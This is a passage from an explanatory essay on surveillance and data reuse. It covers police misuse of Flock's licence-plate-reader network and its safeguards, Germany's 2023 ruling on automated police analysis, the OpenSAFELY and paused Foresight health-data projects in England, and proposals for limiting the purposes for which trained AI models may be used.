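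The login is therefore the closest thing to a boundary. Flock encrypts the data on the camera, in transit and in storage, which protects it from thieves, but any approved user can read the results. The remaining restraints all concern use: the officer must give a reason for each search, the system logs it, and old scans expire. Each agency can loosen most of these settings for itself, and Flock can change the defaults for everyone.

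On 13 August 2026 Flock cut its default storage period from 30 days to seven. Its chief executive, Langley (2026), explained in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that over 90% of officers' searches without a full plate number happen within a week. Existing customers keep their current periods unless they change them. Agencies can still store scans for up to a year if an elected official or governing body approves, according to The Washington Post's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026).

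At 20 billion scans a month, Flock's whole network would still hold about 4.7 billion records if it kept them for seven days. Britain keeps its police licence plate records for 12 months. At roughly 60 million reads a day, the figure in The Next Web's *Flock Safety cuts data retention to seven days*, that comes to about 22 billion records, slightly more than Flock's network would hold at 30 days.

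### What the reason box stopped

Flock Safety's *How Flock Protects* lists the search reason under "Purpose Limitation" and says that nobody can search "just because", but the reason field recorded whatever the officer typed. In June 2025 Flock began blocking searches whose stated reason was illegal in the state that owned the cameras. The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties organisation, reported that officers soon discovered that "investigation" or even "hehehe" would get through. Flock then required officers to choose an offence from a menu. Colwell, in *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*, described this as a guard against prohibited uses, but officers could still choose an offence unrelated to the search.

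| Control | Introduced | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked search terms | June 2025 | Officers can type something else |
| Case code | Optional from July 2025, compulsory by the end of 2026 | An officer could attach a genuine case to an unrelated plate |
| Offence menu | December 2025 | Officers can pick any offence |
| Audit Assistance, which flags unusual searching | April 2026, compulsory by the end of 2026 | The agency's own administrator reviews the alerts |
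| Offence filter, which limits what other agencies may search for | Announced August 2026 | It depends on the offence the searcher declares |

The case code is the most useful of these, because a reviewer can compare it with the case file afterwards. Langley doesn't describe any check that the case involves the plate being searched. In an emergency, officers can skip the code, and Flock flags the search for review.

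With all of these controls, the searcher can still access the scans. The controls depend on the searcher's own description of the purpose. They are weaker than the encryption AUTOPSY used for cars, where a company without the right key could not open the data.

### Immigration, abortion and former partners

In 2025 researchers obtained Flock's search logs from the police in Danville, Illinois. Because other agencies could search Danville's cameras as part of a national query, the logs recorded searches from around the country. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* counted more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had made for federal officers or with a possible immigration purpose. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had no contract with Flock. Officers typed reasons such as "ICE" and "illegal immigration", and every search with "immigration"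 as its reason came after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

The whole data set held more than 4 million searches, according to Suncoast Searchlight's *How we analyzed the Flock license plate reader data* (2025), so about one in a thousand concerned immigration. But that share includes only searches whose purpose the researchers could identify. La Voz, a Hudson Valley publication, described a later report on New York in which officers appeared to have logged immigration searches as "investigation" or "inv."

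Federal agents also had more direct access to the data. Researchers at the University of Washington (2025) found that at least eight police agencies in Washington state had apparently turned on sharing with the Border Patrol. Between May and August 2025, the Border Patrol also apparently had access to data from at least ten other agencies that had never explicitly authorised it. In Illinois, where the law forbids using plate data for immigration enforcement, a state audit found that Flock had given Customs and Border Protection access through a pilot programme. According to the campaign group Ban the Cams' *After Oak Park cut ties, state says Flock Safety broke the law* (2025), Flock's own leadership had not known of it. Flock paused its federal pilots and, in August 2025, removed federal agencies from its statewide and national lookups.

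That closed one route but left others open. 404 Media reported that federal personnel ran an immigration search with a local officer's password in Palos Heights, Illinois. EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) describes a hot list, used by agencies across the country, that targets immigrants for ICE. Nobody has to run a search to use a hot list, because the cameras compare each passing car's plate with it. Changing the list changes which plates the cameras flag, and critics objected to Apple's photo scanner for the same reason.

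In May 2025, an officer in Johnson County, Texas, ran two searches with the note "had an abortion, search for female". EFF found that the second search alone covered 6,809 networks and 83,345 cameras across nearly the entire country. It included states where abortion is legal and whose residents had never agreed to help look for a woman who had had one. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but records released later showed that his deputies had opened a death investigation into the fetus.

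EFF's larger collection of logs covers more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. Agencies logged hundreds of searches related to political demonstrations. Over a slightly longer period, more than 80 agencies used stereotyped terms for Romani people in their searches, often without mentioning a suspected crime.

Officers also tracked people they knew. In August 2026 The Washington Post counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had accused of misusing plate readers, 46 of them on Flock's system. In 26 cases, investigators said the targets were the officer's current or former partners, their new partners, or women the officer wanted to meet. By September the newspaper's count of accused police employees had reached 100, according to Slashdot's *Five Police Officers Criminally Charged for Misusing Flock Cameras in Indianapolis* (2026).

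One of the 50 was the police chief of Braselton, Georgia. Logs show about 600 searches for the plates of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter, many of them between midnight and 4 a.m. The girlfriend had asked a mechanic three times to look for a tracker on her car. Prosecutors charged the chief with stalking, but he died before trial. In Kansas, a lieutenant told his former wife the location of a day-care centre that she had kept secret from him. He pleaded guilty to stalking and computer crime.

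Storing the scans for less time would have done little to protect either woman. An officer who searches every few days can keep his own record of what he finds, so deleting the scans after a week barely hinders him. The seven-day limit mainly protects people whom nobody is watching yet, because someone who becomes interested in them next month can't look back more than a week.

### Cancelled contracts and new laws

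Flock made its August 2026 changes about a week after the Post's investigation. Langley said the company had left the case code and automatic review optional because it expected local officials to require them, but they had not. Only about a third of Flock's law enforcement customers had turned on the review tool. ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) reports that on 2 December Flock announced it was cutting 391 jobs, about 28% of its staff, and said it would soon release another product to prevent misuse, but did not explain how it would work.

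Secure Justice, a group that opposes surveillance, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). Ninety of them left in August 2026. The Los Angeles police had left in July, and San Diego's council voted in November to end the streetlight system described earlier. A council member in Santa Cruz, California, told NPR (2026) that the company kept making mistakes and putting local data at risk. The city could not be sure that its data would not be used for immigration enforcement.

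Cancelling a contract does not always stop the cameras. Hughes (2026), in *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer*, reported that some police departments had unplugged or removed cameras themselves after Flock ignored requests to take them down. Because Flock owns the cameras, a customer that wants to end collection may have to rely on Flock or disable them itself.

Five states had passed laws on plate readers by April 2026, according to Flock Safety (2026). New York's Local Cops, Local Crimes Act, which took effect that August, bans formal and informal agreements under which local police help enforce immigration law. But some departments that apparently searched Flock for ICE had no formal agreement, so whether the law covers them depends on how courts interpret its ban on informal ones. In Idaho, the attorney general said he could not prosecute a sheriff who had repeatedly looked up his wife's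 car, because misusing a plate reader was not a crime in its own right.

### New questions for old pictures

A plate reader is built to record which plate passed a camera and when. A plate's seven letters and digits carry about 36 bits, which limits what any later model could learn from them, as with the ten-bit head count. But Flock also keeps the photograph, which at 100 kilobytes is 800,000 bits, and an image model can be used to answer new questions about it later.

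Flock's free-text search, FreeForm, uses such a model. Instead of choosing from a menu of colours and makes, an officer types a description in ordinary words, such as a red pickup with a ladder on the roof. A common way to build this kind of search uses two neural networks trained together on pictures and their captions. One turns an image *x* into a list of numbers *g(x)*, and the other turns a text query *q* into a list of the same length, *f(q)*. Training pushes the two lists to point in similar directions when the text describes the image, so the search engine ranks each stored image by

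$$s(q,x) = \frac{f(q)\cdot g(x)}{\lVert f(q)\rVert \, \lVert g(x)\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the directions match exactly and lower when they differ. The engine can compute *g(x)* once for each picture and then answer any number of queries cheaply. Nobody has to decide in advance what the queries will be. The operator can also run a better model over the old pictures, so an archive gains new uses without a single new camera.

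These searches also flag the wrong people. In a city with 100 cameras, a seven-day search covers about 3.9 million scans at Flock's average rate. If the model wrongly matches one scan in 10,000 (an invented figure), the officer gets about 390 false matches. Someone can usually check a plate match by rereading the plate, but there is no definite check for a match to "suspicious van".

Real-time crime centres extend this kind of searching beyond roads. These police control rooms combine data from many sources on one screen, and many use Fusus, a product of the police-equipment company Axon. According to NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026), Fusus can pull in data from body and dashboard cameras, emergency calls, gunshot detectors, city cameras, and the cameras of businesses that opt in. Just over 100 agencies used it in 2024, and Axon says the number has since more than doubled. *Neighborhood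 Watch Out* (Lipton, 2023) explains that Fusus also sells hardware that lets police view privately owned cameras.

An Oklahoma City police captain told NPR that without a single platform, analysts could use 40 separate systems, but it would slow them down. That delay was a weak, unplanned form of separation, because each system had its own login and limits, and combining them took enough work that officers needed a good reason to do it. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told NPR he found the focus on Flock puzzling, because crime centres combine plate readers with drones and video analysis and let police look back at past events. In Berkeley, California, *Flock Safety* (2026), a letter from the Police Accountability Board to the city council, focused on the combined effect of three camera and video proposals that came up at once.

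Amazon's doorbell camera company, Ring, brought the same change to private homes. When somebody reports a lost dog in Ring's app, its Search Party feature scans recent video from nearby outdoor Ring cameras for similar-looking dogs. The owner of a camera with a possible match gets an alert and decides whether to share the clip. Ring launched the feature in late 2025 and turned it on by default for eligible cameras, which most owners had bought to see who was at the door. A Super Bowl advertisement in February 2026 provoked a backlash because a similar system could search for a person. Ring replied that Search Party does not process human biometrics. Ring already offered a separate feature, Familiar Faces, that recognises people the owner has labelled.

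Security Systems News reported that Ring also planned to let police who use Flock ask camera owners for footage through Ring's Community Requests feature. Flock Safety (2026) announced on 12 February, four days after the advertisement, that the two companies had cancelled the plan.

Ring cameras can separate collection from analysis through end-to-end encryption, which is off by default. It locks the video with keys on the owner's devices, so Amazon cannot watch it. Turning it on disables person detection, AI descriptions of clips, text search of recordings, Familiar Faces and viewing on Ring's website. Search Party doesn't work either, because Amazon's servers cannot scan the video. Most of these features require Amazon to run inference on the footage, so an owner who wants to keep it private has to give up nearly all of the camera's smart features.

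That trade-off follows from where Ring analyses the video. In Apple's HomeKit Secure Video, a hub in the home detects people, animals and vehicles, then encrypts the video before uploading it. The owner gets detection without letting the storage company see the footage. But a search across a whole neighbourhood would have to run on many homes' hubs, which would again raise the question of who may choose what to search for.

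### The case for limiting use

Defenders of these systems usually argue that the law should control what police do with data but leave them free to collect it. President Obama's science advisers made the general case in a 2014 report on big data that urged policymakers to focus more on uses and less on collection. They argued that sensors are everywhere and that the same data can help or harm people depending on how it is used.

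Police add that they cannot know in advance which records will matter. A car recorded passing a petrol station on Monday may turn out on Thursday to have carried a kidnapper. Langley cites the abduction of an 11-year-old girl in Tennessee, which police ended with Flock's help, and says that in July 2026 Flock detected over 1,000 missing people and over 20,000 stolen cars. The crossing camera that only counts pedestrians could not have done any of this. San Diego's streetlights showed the same benefit when they recorded a deputy's unlawful shooting, though nobody had installed them to investigate the police.

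This is a strong argument against deleting everything at the sensor but a much weaker defence of open-ended searching, because the flexibility that lets police find the kidnapper also let an officer in Texas look for a woman who had had an abortion. In the system, the two searches differ only in what the officer types. Flock Safety's *Flock's response to common concerns*, a briefing for local officials, answers the "slippery slope" objection with democratic authorisation, good policies and community engagement. These safeguards can work when one city governs its own cameras, but a search of 6,809 networks falls under the rules of whichever agency runs it, and most of the people it covers never voted for that agency's leaders.

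The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The Post reported Flock's figure as a million crimes a year that its scans helped officers *investigate*, while Langley wrote of more than a million crimes *solved* with its help. Even the larger claim implies about 240,000 scans per crime, and neither figure shows how many cases police would have solved anyway. In 2024 Flock claimed to help solve 10% of reported crime in the United States, but one of the two outside academics who oversaw the study behind that claim later said he had concerns about its data.

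Independent research has found smaller effects. In an experiment published in 2011, Cynthia Lum and colleagues at George Mason University randomly assigned police patrols with plate readers to some crime hot spots in two neighbouring parts of Virginia, and found no detectable reduction in crime. The patrols used mobile readers, so the result is weak evidence about dense networks of fixed cameras with a searchable history. Christopher Koper and Lum later compared large American police departments and found modest evidence that those with many readers solved more car thefts and robberies. Plate readers probably help solve crimes in which a car is the main clue, but there is little evidence that they prevent much crime overall.

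Finding stolen cars also requires the least data. New Hampshire requires police to delete plate scans within three minutes unless they match a list of wanted vehicles. Under such a rule, a camera can still flag a stolen car or an abductor whose plate the police already know, but it cannot show which cars were near a burglary the night before. The archive's value therefore lies in these retrospective searches, and Flock's own figures suggest that most of them happen within days. The ACLU recommends keeping scans for 48 hours, a compromise that would preserve some of that value.

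### Who found the abuse

The case for limiting use also depends on catching people who break the rules. Langley argues that the officers' arrests prove the safeguards work. "Flock actually found cops that abused their power," he told the Post. In many of these cases, the logs supplied evidence that a victim could not have produced, including exact counts and times. An officer who had followed his former wife in an unmarked car would have left much less evidence.

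But search logs expose misuse only if someone reviews them. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026), a running list by a law firm that is suing over plate readers, found that only a few of its dozens of cases began with an internal investigation. Most came to light because a victim complained. It attributes the discovery of at least six cases to an internal or departmental audit and at least five to a journalist's inquiry. Prosecutors in Lufkin, Texas, accuse an officer of searching more than 10,000 times for his former girlfriend and people she knew, a pattern that even a quick monthly check of search totals should have revealed.

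Indianapolis had 301 cameras and, until recently, no regular audits. The Post found from public records that one officer had apparently searched for three people's vehicles 3,759 times in ten months. The police then audited the whole system and found more abuse. Prosecutors charged five officers in September 2026. The county prosecutor credited the newspaper with prompting much of this, and said that many of the proposed safeguards would not have prevented the abuse. For example, one of the accused had used a colleague's login, so the system recorded his searches under the colleague's name.

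Outsiders could find these cases only because some agencies release their logs. The website Have I Been Flocked collects these logs and lets people look up their own plates, but according to the site, its data is incomplete because few governments provide it. Denver officials repeatedly pointed to the logs as a safeguard, then took more than three months to release them, according to the ACLU of Colorado. *Cops Play Hide and Seek About Using Spy Tech to Avoid Scrutiny* (Gullo and Schwartz, 2026) reports that some departments conceal their use of plate readers to avoid public records requests.

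Flock's newer audit tool may be better at catching misuse. The Next Web reported that Savannah's police sacked six employees in August 2026 after finding their searches with the tool, which is optional. Most recorded abuse happened before the tool's general release in April 2026, so the tool can't be judged on those cases. But Flock has not published its criteria for abnormal searching, and the ACLU notes that no independent body has evaluated the tool. Without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can tell whether the tool catches 95% of them or 5%. The 100 accused employees, a minimum count, are 0.07% of Flock's 140,000 active users.

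In some towns the administrator who receives the alerts is the police chief, and several chiefs are among those accused of misuse. At the University of Georgia, the employee whose 85 searches broke the rules worked in IT and had administrative access. Flock plans to lock out suspicious users until an administrator reviews them, but this does not help when the suspicious user is the administrator.

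Schwartz and Cao (2026) of EFF argue in *Require Police to Get a Warrant to Search ALPR Data* that a judge should approve searches of stored plate data. A warrant would put the decision outside the department, and no judge would have approved 600 searches for a chief's former girlfriend. Warrants would also slow urgent searches, so the rule would need an exception for emergencies, which officers could abuse. *Chatrie* did not settle whether the Constitution already requires a warrant for plate searches, because it concerned records that users had stored with a company. A court upheld Norfolk, Virginia's cameras in January 2026, five months before *Chatrie*, and the residents who sued said they would appeal, according to the Institute for Justice.

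### Germany's separate test for analysis

Most of the American debate is about access to the records. On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on what police may do with records they already hold lawfully. Since 2017 the state of Hesse had run hessenDATA, a platform built on software from the American company Palantir that links separate police databases and searches them together. Hamburg had passed a law allowing similar analysis but had not yet used it. Journalists, lawyers and activists challenged both states' laws with the help of the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), a German litigation group.

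The court held that automated analysis intrudes on people's right to control information about themselves in two ways. It reuses data that police collected for another purpose, and it can combine records to produce new knowledge about a person that none of them contained separately. This second intrusion counts separately from the original collection. Permission to collect each record does not cover it, so the legislature must also provide a legal basis for the analysis.

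For reuse, the court applied rules from its 2016 judgment on the federal criminal police. The authority that collected the data may generally keep using them for the same task and to protect the same interests. For a new purpose, a court applies the hypothetical re-collection test, asking whether the police could lawfully have collected the data again for that purpose by comparably intrusive means. The new use must protect interests, or pursue crimes, that are serious enough to justify such collection. The data must usually also contain a concrete lead, so police cannot reuse them simply because they might turn out to be interesting.

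In the American cases, the test would separate uses that Flock's offence menu treats alike. Police who had recorded cars to find kidnappers could probably use a scan to catch a murderer. They would struggle to use it to find somebody whose only offence was overstaying a visa, since that would hardly justify recording everyone's journeys in the first place. The test also depends on the seriousness of the new use and the lead behind it, and an officer cannot establish either by typing a word in a box.

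How intrusive the analysis itself is depends on how much data goes in, what kind, and how freely the software can combine it. If the law allows wide-ranging analysis, police may use it only to protect especially important interests, such as life, physical safety or liberty, and only when there is a sufficiently specific danger. If legislators restrict the data and the methods, a lower threshold can be enough, which lets police use the system in more situations.

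Hesse's and Hamburg's laws failed because they set almost no such limits. They let police analyze almost any data by almost any method to prevent a long list of crimes, even before any specific danger existed. The court said the laws' wording let police create broad profiles of people, groups and social circles with one click. Police databases also include witnesses, victims and people who reported a crime, and a link in the software could draw any of them into an investigation. The court added that self-learning systems bring special risks because they may produce their own criteria, which people then struggle to check, and could lead to discrimination.

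The court struck down Hamburg's provision with immediate effect. It let Hesse continue under restrictions until the end of September 2023, and Hesse passed a new version that July, which set different conditions and data limits for different degrees of danger. Bavaria gave its police a legal basis for their own Palantir-based platform in 2024, and Baden-Württemberg followed in November 2025. GFF has filed complaints against the laws of Hesse, North Rhine-Westphalia and Bavaria, most recently in July 2025, arguing that they still allow police to analyse data about too many people who have done nothing wrong. The court had not decided any of the three by the end of 2025.

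## Health records: research access and the reuse of trained models

Medical research raises the question the German court answered for the police, whether permission to hold records covers a new way of analysing them. In England, the question arose over the records of general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors who keep a file on nearly everyone. Two projects, OpenSAFELY and Foresight, analysed these records inside a secure system. OpenSAFELY now supports research on any health topic. Foresight, an AI model trained on the medical histories of about 57 million people, has been on hold since 2025 because doctors' organisations objected that the GP data was meant for Covid-19 research.

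Both projects ran in a trusted research environment, also called a secure data environment, where researchers work on the data without receiving a copy.

### OpenSAFELY sends the program to the records

English GP practices mostly keep their records on software from two suppliers, TPP and Optum. In spring 2020, researchers at the University of Oxford and their partners built OpenSAFELY so that studies could run inside the suppliers' own systems. Its first big study, which Elizabeth Williamson and colleagues published in *Nature* that July, asked which patients were most likely to die of Covid-19. On today's version of the platform, researchers would tackle that question like this:

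1. They decide what counts as, say, diabetes. GPs can record one condition under many codes, so the platform has a public tool for building and sharing lists of them.
2. They write a program that selects the patients and does the statistics, and they test it on randomly generated dummy data.
3. They publish the program online and press a button to submit it.
4. The program runs on the real records in a secure zone within the supplier's domain. A public website shows who requested the run, what it did and when.
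5. Checkers inspect the results in a closed area called Airlock and can ask for changes. Approved summaries leave, and many results never do.

The Bennett Institute, the Oxford group that runs OpenSAFELY, describes the public code and log in its *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024*. OpenSAFELY's technical documentation covers the secure zone, and a 2025 article from the institute covers the checks.

For the Covid question, the program fits a Cox model, a standard method for comparing how quickly people in different groups die or fall ill. It treats the risk to patient *i* on day *t* as

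$$h_i(t) = h_0(t)\,\exp(\beta_1 x_{i1} + \dots + \beta_k x_{ik}),$$

where *h₀* is a baseline risk that everyone shares, each *x* is a characteristic (1 for a man and 0 for a woman, for instance) and each β measures how much that characteristic matters. The researchers need the βs, not the patients. Williamson and colleagues' analysis covered 17,278,392 adults and 10,926 deaths. With other factors held equal, men's risk was 1.59 times women's, and Black and South Asian patients' risk was nearly one and a half times that of white patients. These findings fit in a few tables, which a checker can read line by line.

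The same study produced results that researchers would normally check by opening a few patient records. In the full model, current smokers seemed slightly less likely to die than people who had never smoked, probably because the model also adjusted for lung diseases that smoking causes. Ethnicity was missing for about a quarter of patients. On OpenSAFELY, researchers have to investigate such results by writing another program and requesting another summary. At a 2023 meeting of people who build research environments, a participant objected that patient data is messy and researchers need to see individual events to judge its quality. According to the RSE TRE Community's *OpenSAFELY community presentation/discussion notes* (2023), the answer was that the stand-in data is "not really synthetic but dummy". Researchers can use dummy data to check that a program runs, but not to find errors in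 the real records, such as a clinic entering weights in the wrong unit.

Despite the restrictions, by early 2025 the platform supported 181 projects from 30 organisations and had produced over a hundred completed outputs, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY in brief* (2025).

The boundary restrains researchers, but not TPP and Optum, which hold the records anyway because practices use their software to treat patients. The health secretary sets the system's purpose by issuing legal orders called Directions. Those of 2020 let OpenSAFELY support research related to Covid-19, and a set issued in 2025 extended it to any healthcare topic. The purpose grew here too, well beyond the emergency that justified the system, but it did so through a published order, and doctors had a say. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported that nobody can use a practice's data under the new service until the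 practice signals its approval. That safeguard may not last, since *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026) describes a proposed shift of control over patient records from clinicians to politicians.

### Foresight learns to continue a medical history

Foresight works like the language models behind chatbots, with medical events in place of words. Researchers from University College London and King's College London turned each patient's record into a dated sequence of codes for diagnoses, procedures, prescriptions, vaccinations and so on, with extra markers for age, sex, ethnicity and the time between events. The model learns to estimate the probability of each event *e* from those before it:

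$$P(e_1,\dots,e_n) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(e_k \mid e_1,\dots,e_{k-1}).$$

A user can forecast with a model like this by giving it one patient's history and having it generate many possible continuations. If 8% of them include a heart attack within a year, the estimated risk is 8%.

The training data held over 10 billion events of more than 40,000 types, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. That is about 175 events per person. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, kept both the data and the trained model in its own secure environment. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but had no access to either. According to the researchers' abstract for the October 2025 conference of HDR UK, a national health-data research institute, the model had 243 million parameters and drew on eight linked datasets.

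| | OpenSAFELY | Foresight |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers work with | Dummy data | De-identified records, inside the environment |
| What they make | The answer to a question they chose beforehand | A model that can predict any event type it learned |
| What may leave | Checked summaries | Checked summaries, though none had left by the pause |
| Public record | Every run, with its code | A project page on the research centre's website |

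The second row caused most of the trouble. Anyone can read Williamson and colleagues' question and see that it concerns Covid-19, but a model that predicts 40,000 kinds of event has no single question to read.

### The permission behind Foresight

Early in the pandemic, NHS England began collecting coded GP records from across the country under Directions that limited their use to Covid-19 purposes. In 2025, the terms for other research bodies still included this condition. For example, UK LLC's *NHS England dataset restrictions* (2025) requires any research on this dataset to relate to Covid-19.

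In 2020 HDR UK obtained approval for a project on cardiovascular disease and Covid-19, which it ran through its British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre. The centre's own board approved further studies under the same approval, including Foresight, which began in 2023. This history comes mainly from *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint by medConfidential, which campaigns for medical confidentiality.

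NHS England had promised that a group including the two main doctors' bodies, the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), would review applications involving GP data. medConfidential found no mention of Foresight in the published minutes. In February 2024, the umbrella project's paperwork still cited reviews from June 2020 and July 2021, before Foresight existed.

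The doctors' bodies learned of the model after its announcement in May 2025. They asked NHS England to stop the processing and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. In its objection, the RCGP said it wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data beyond its intended purpose.

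The researchers have a reasonable case for their use of the data. Their main tests concerned hospital admission and death within 30 days of Covid-19. They also tested the model on all kinds of medical events from 2023 to see how well it captured the pandemic's indirect effects. Covid-19 delayed operations, cancelled check-ups and left some people with lasting illness, so a study of its effects has to cover more than infections. NHS England says that population-wide data lets the model cover minority groups and rare diseases, which smaller datasets miss. It also said that members of the public had helped approve the research.

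The team's own publicity weakens the case. The UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's announcement, *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, described predicting heart attacks or any new diagnosis, and shifting healthcare towards prevention. NHS England's page lists uses "beyond COVID-19-related research" as a future aim, which is an acknowledgement that the current permission is limited to Covid-19, but also shows that the team wanted to go further. If the pandemic's indirect effects include every illness anyone has had since 2020, the limit excludes hardly any medical research, and it is difficult to believe that GPs understood it that way when they supplied the records.

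### What the secure environment could and could not settle

Nobody in this dispute says that records leaked. Even medConfidential, the project's harshest critic, said the model was in a locked folder under NHS England's control. The environment controlled who could log in and what could be taken out, but the doctors were asking why the data was there.

British research environments usually follow the Five Safes framework, which covers people, projects, settings, data and outputs. Software can enforce much of the settings part, but a committee uses an application form to judge whether a project is "safe". In Foresight's case, the committee belonged to the organisation promoting the research. If medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* is right that every project under the umbrella agreement could reach all the data the centre held, technical limits inside the environment did not make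 up for that. The agreement covered 49 datasets, and Foresight needed eight.

Removing names did not settle the purpose question either. Health data usually keeps its detail after the identifiers are removed, because the detail makes it useful. medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has had three children. Her name and the children's birthdays are removed, but the dates of her maternity care remain, which are almost certainly unique to her. Even within the five years of records that Foresight used, there are hundreds of millions of ways to space three births. Someone who knew the dates could find her and read the rest of her history. For this reason, the ICO's guidance treats data with the names replaced by codes as personal data. The purpose also determined whose records were included. Patients in England can opt out of uses of their data beyond their own care, but the pandemic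 rules set that choice aside. If Foresight was not really a Covid-19 project, there was no good reason to include the people who had opted out.

The environment did make the pause effective, because NHS England could cut off access to the data and the model together without having to ask anyone to return or delete a copy. A pause would have been less effective in a weaker environment. UK Biobank, which holds health data on half a million volunteers, also says that research takes place on its secure platform. But according to medConfidential, the platform had a function for downloading the data, and copies ended up online.

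Releasing the model itself would have been much riskier than releasing a table. At the usual 32 bits each, its 243 million parameters hold about 7.8 billion bits, or 136 for every person in the training data. That is about four times as many as it takes to give everyone alive a unique number. Training does not spread this capacity evenly across patients or use it to store their files, and most of it probably goes to general patterns. But researchers have repeatedly got language models to reproduce passages of their training text, and a very unusual patient history seems especially likely to be reproduced in this way. A checker can read a table of 30 risk ratios, but nobody can read 243 million weights and certify that they contain no patient's data. Simon Thompson listed this among the open problems for research environments at the conference where the Foresight team spoke, according to HDR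 UK's programme. The options Thompson named include limiting how often people can query a released model and monitoring its answers.

medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) proposes a simpler rule, that researchers should test models inside the environment and take out only what they learn. That would suit a finding such as which patients benefit from a drug. It would not suit a tool meant for use in clinics, which has to run on new patients, so the health service would have to send their histories into the environment and bring the predictions back.

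### The dispute in 2026

Foresight remains paused. In a preprint published in August 2026 and quoted by medConfidential, its researchers say they had trained several versions of the model and computed performance scores, but had not asked to export any results when their access stopped. So there is no public evidence of how well the model predicts anything, despite the claims in the 2025 announcement. According to medConfidential, the team has not submitted the project to NHS England's independent advisory group on data. When that group examined other studies that HDR UK had approved under the same umbrella, it initially declined to support most of them, and NHS England withdrew HDR UK's power to approve its own studies.

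The ICO's conclusions are known mainly through the campaigners. According to medConfidential, the regulator accepted that Foresight was a Covid-19 project and held that NHS England, not HDR UK, was legally responsible for the data, but also found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules. ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when responding to a request for it. If medConfidential is right, the findings partly support both sides, because the ICO accepted the project's purpose, at least as the researchers described it, but found fault with the approval process.

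Meanwhile, the government has widened the purpose of the same GP dataset. New Directions in February 2026 allow three approved studies, UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England, to use it for participants who have consented to research. NHS England's *GP data for consented research service* describes this as a new purpose for data it already collects, and NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* explains that GP practices did not have to do anything. HDR UK's *Linking GP data for consenting research participants is gamechanger* (2026) argues that GP records hold the earliest signs of disease, often long before patients reach hospital. Doctors' representatives had warned that repurposing the dataset without asking patients could damage fragile trust, according to Digital Health's *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (2025).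 The health department replied that it would share data only where a patient had given explicit consent.

These Directions don't apply to Foresight, because the 57 million people whose records it was trained on never signed up for a study. General data-protection law would probably have restricted Foresight less than the Covid-19 Directions did, because the law makes some allowance for reusing data in scientific research. The doctors could object so effectively only because the Covid-19 Directions permitted fewer uses than that law.

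### A purpose for the model as well as the data

Foresight's trained model is still inside the environment, but Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Hannah Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, are concerned about models that have left the setting they were trained in. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* describes a hypothetical case in which a university hospital builds a model to detect depression, using voice recordings volunteered by psychiatric patients. The hospital then sells the model to an insurer, which runs it on recordings of callers to its telephone hotline. In their summary of the project, a company that evaluates job interviews obtains the model. Applicants who never gave the hospital any data might then be turned down because they sound depressed, and a tool that patients helped to build would be used against people like them.

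The GDPR covers parts of this story and misses the middle:

- **Collecting the recordings.** The law applies, because the recordings are personal data. Turning them into anonymous data is itself a use of personal data, so the law covers that step too.
- **Training and selling the model.** The law does not apply to anonymous data. If the hospital anonymised the recordings properly and the model's weights reveal nobody, it can train the model and sell it without a purpose test.
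- **Scoring an applicant.** The law applies again, because the applicant's voice is personal data. But an applicant who refuses consent may simply lose the chance of a job or policy. The insurer could also feed the model's score into a larger calculation without ever storing or displaying a diagnosis.

The gap exists only if the model's weights are anonymous. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Its developer has to show that people are very unlikely to be able to extract the training data. A careless developer would fail this test, but the hospital in the example would pass it, because its patients' privacy is intact and the people harmed are not its patients.

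Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two rules to close the gap. Under the first, anyone may train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. Under the second, anyone who trains a model on a dataset must be able to prove why the data was collected, and must keep to that purpose. Without the second rule, the hospital could pass on the anonymised recordings and the insurer could train its own detector. They also propose that developers register models that carry a high risk of harmful reuse with a supervisory authority.

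### How the proposal holds up

The rules work well for the depression detector because one group collected one kind of data for one reason, but they work badly for a general-purpose language model, which learns from billions of pages that people wrote for many different reasons. Taken literally, the first rule would allow almost no use of such a model. If the developer could declare that it had collected the pages "to train general-purpose AI", the rule would allow every use. An employer also might not need the hospital's model if a general model that understands speech could judge an applicant's mood from the recording. Only a rule about the use itself would stop that employer. The EU's AI Act regulates use by treating AI for screening job applicants as high-risk and banning systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. Whether depression counts as an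 emotion under that ban is debatable.

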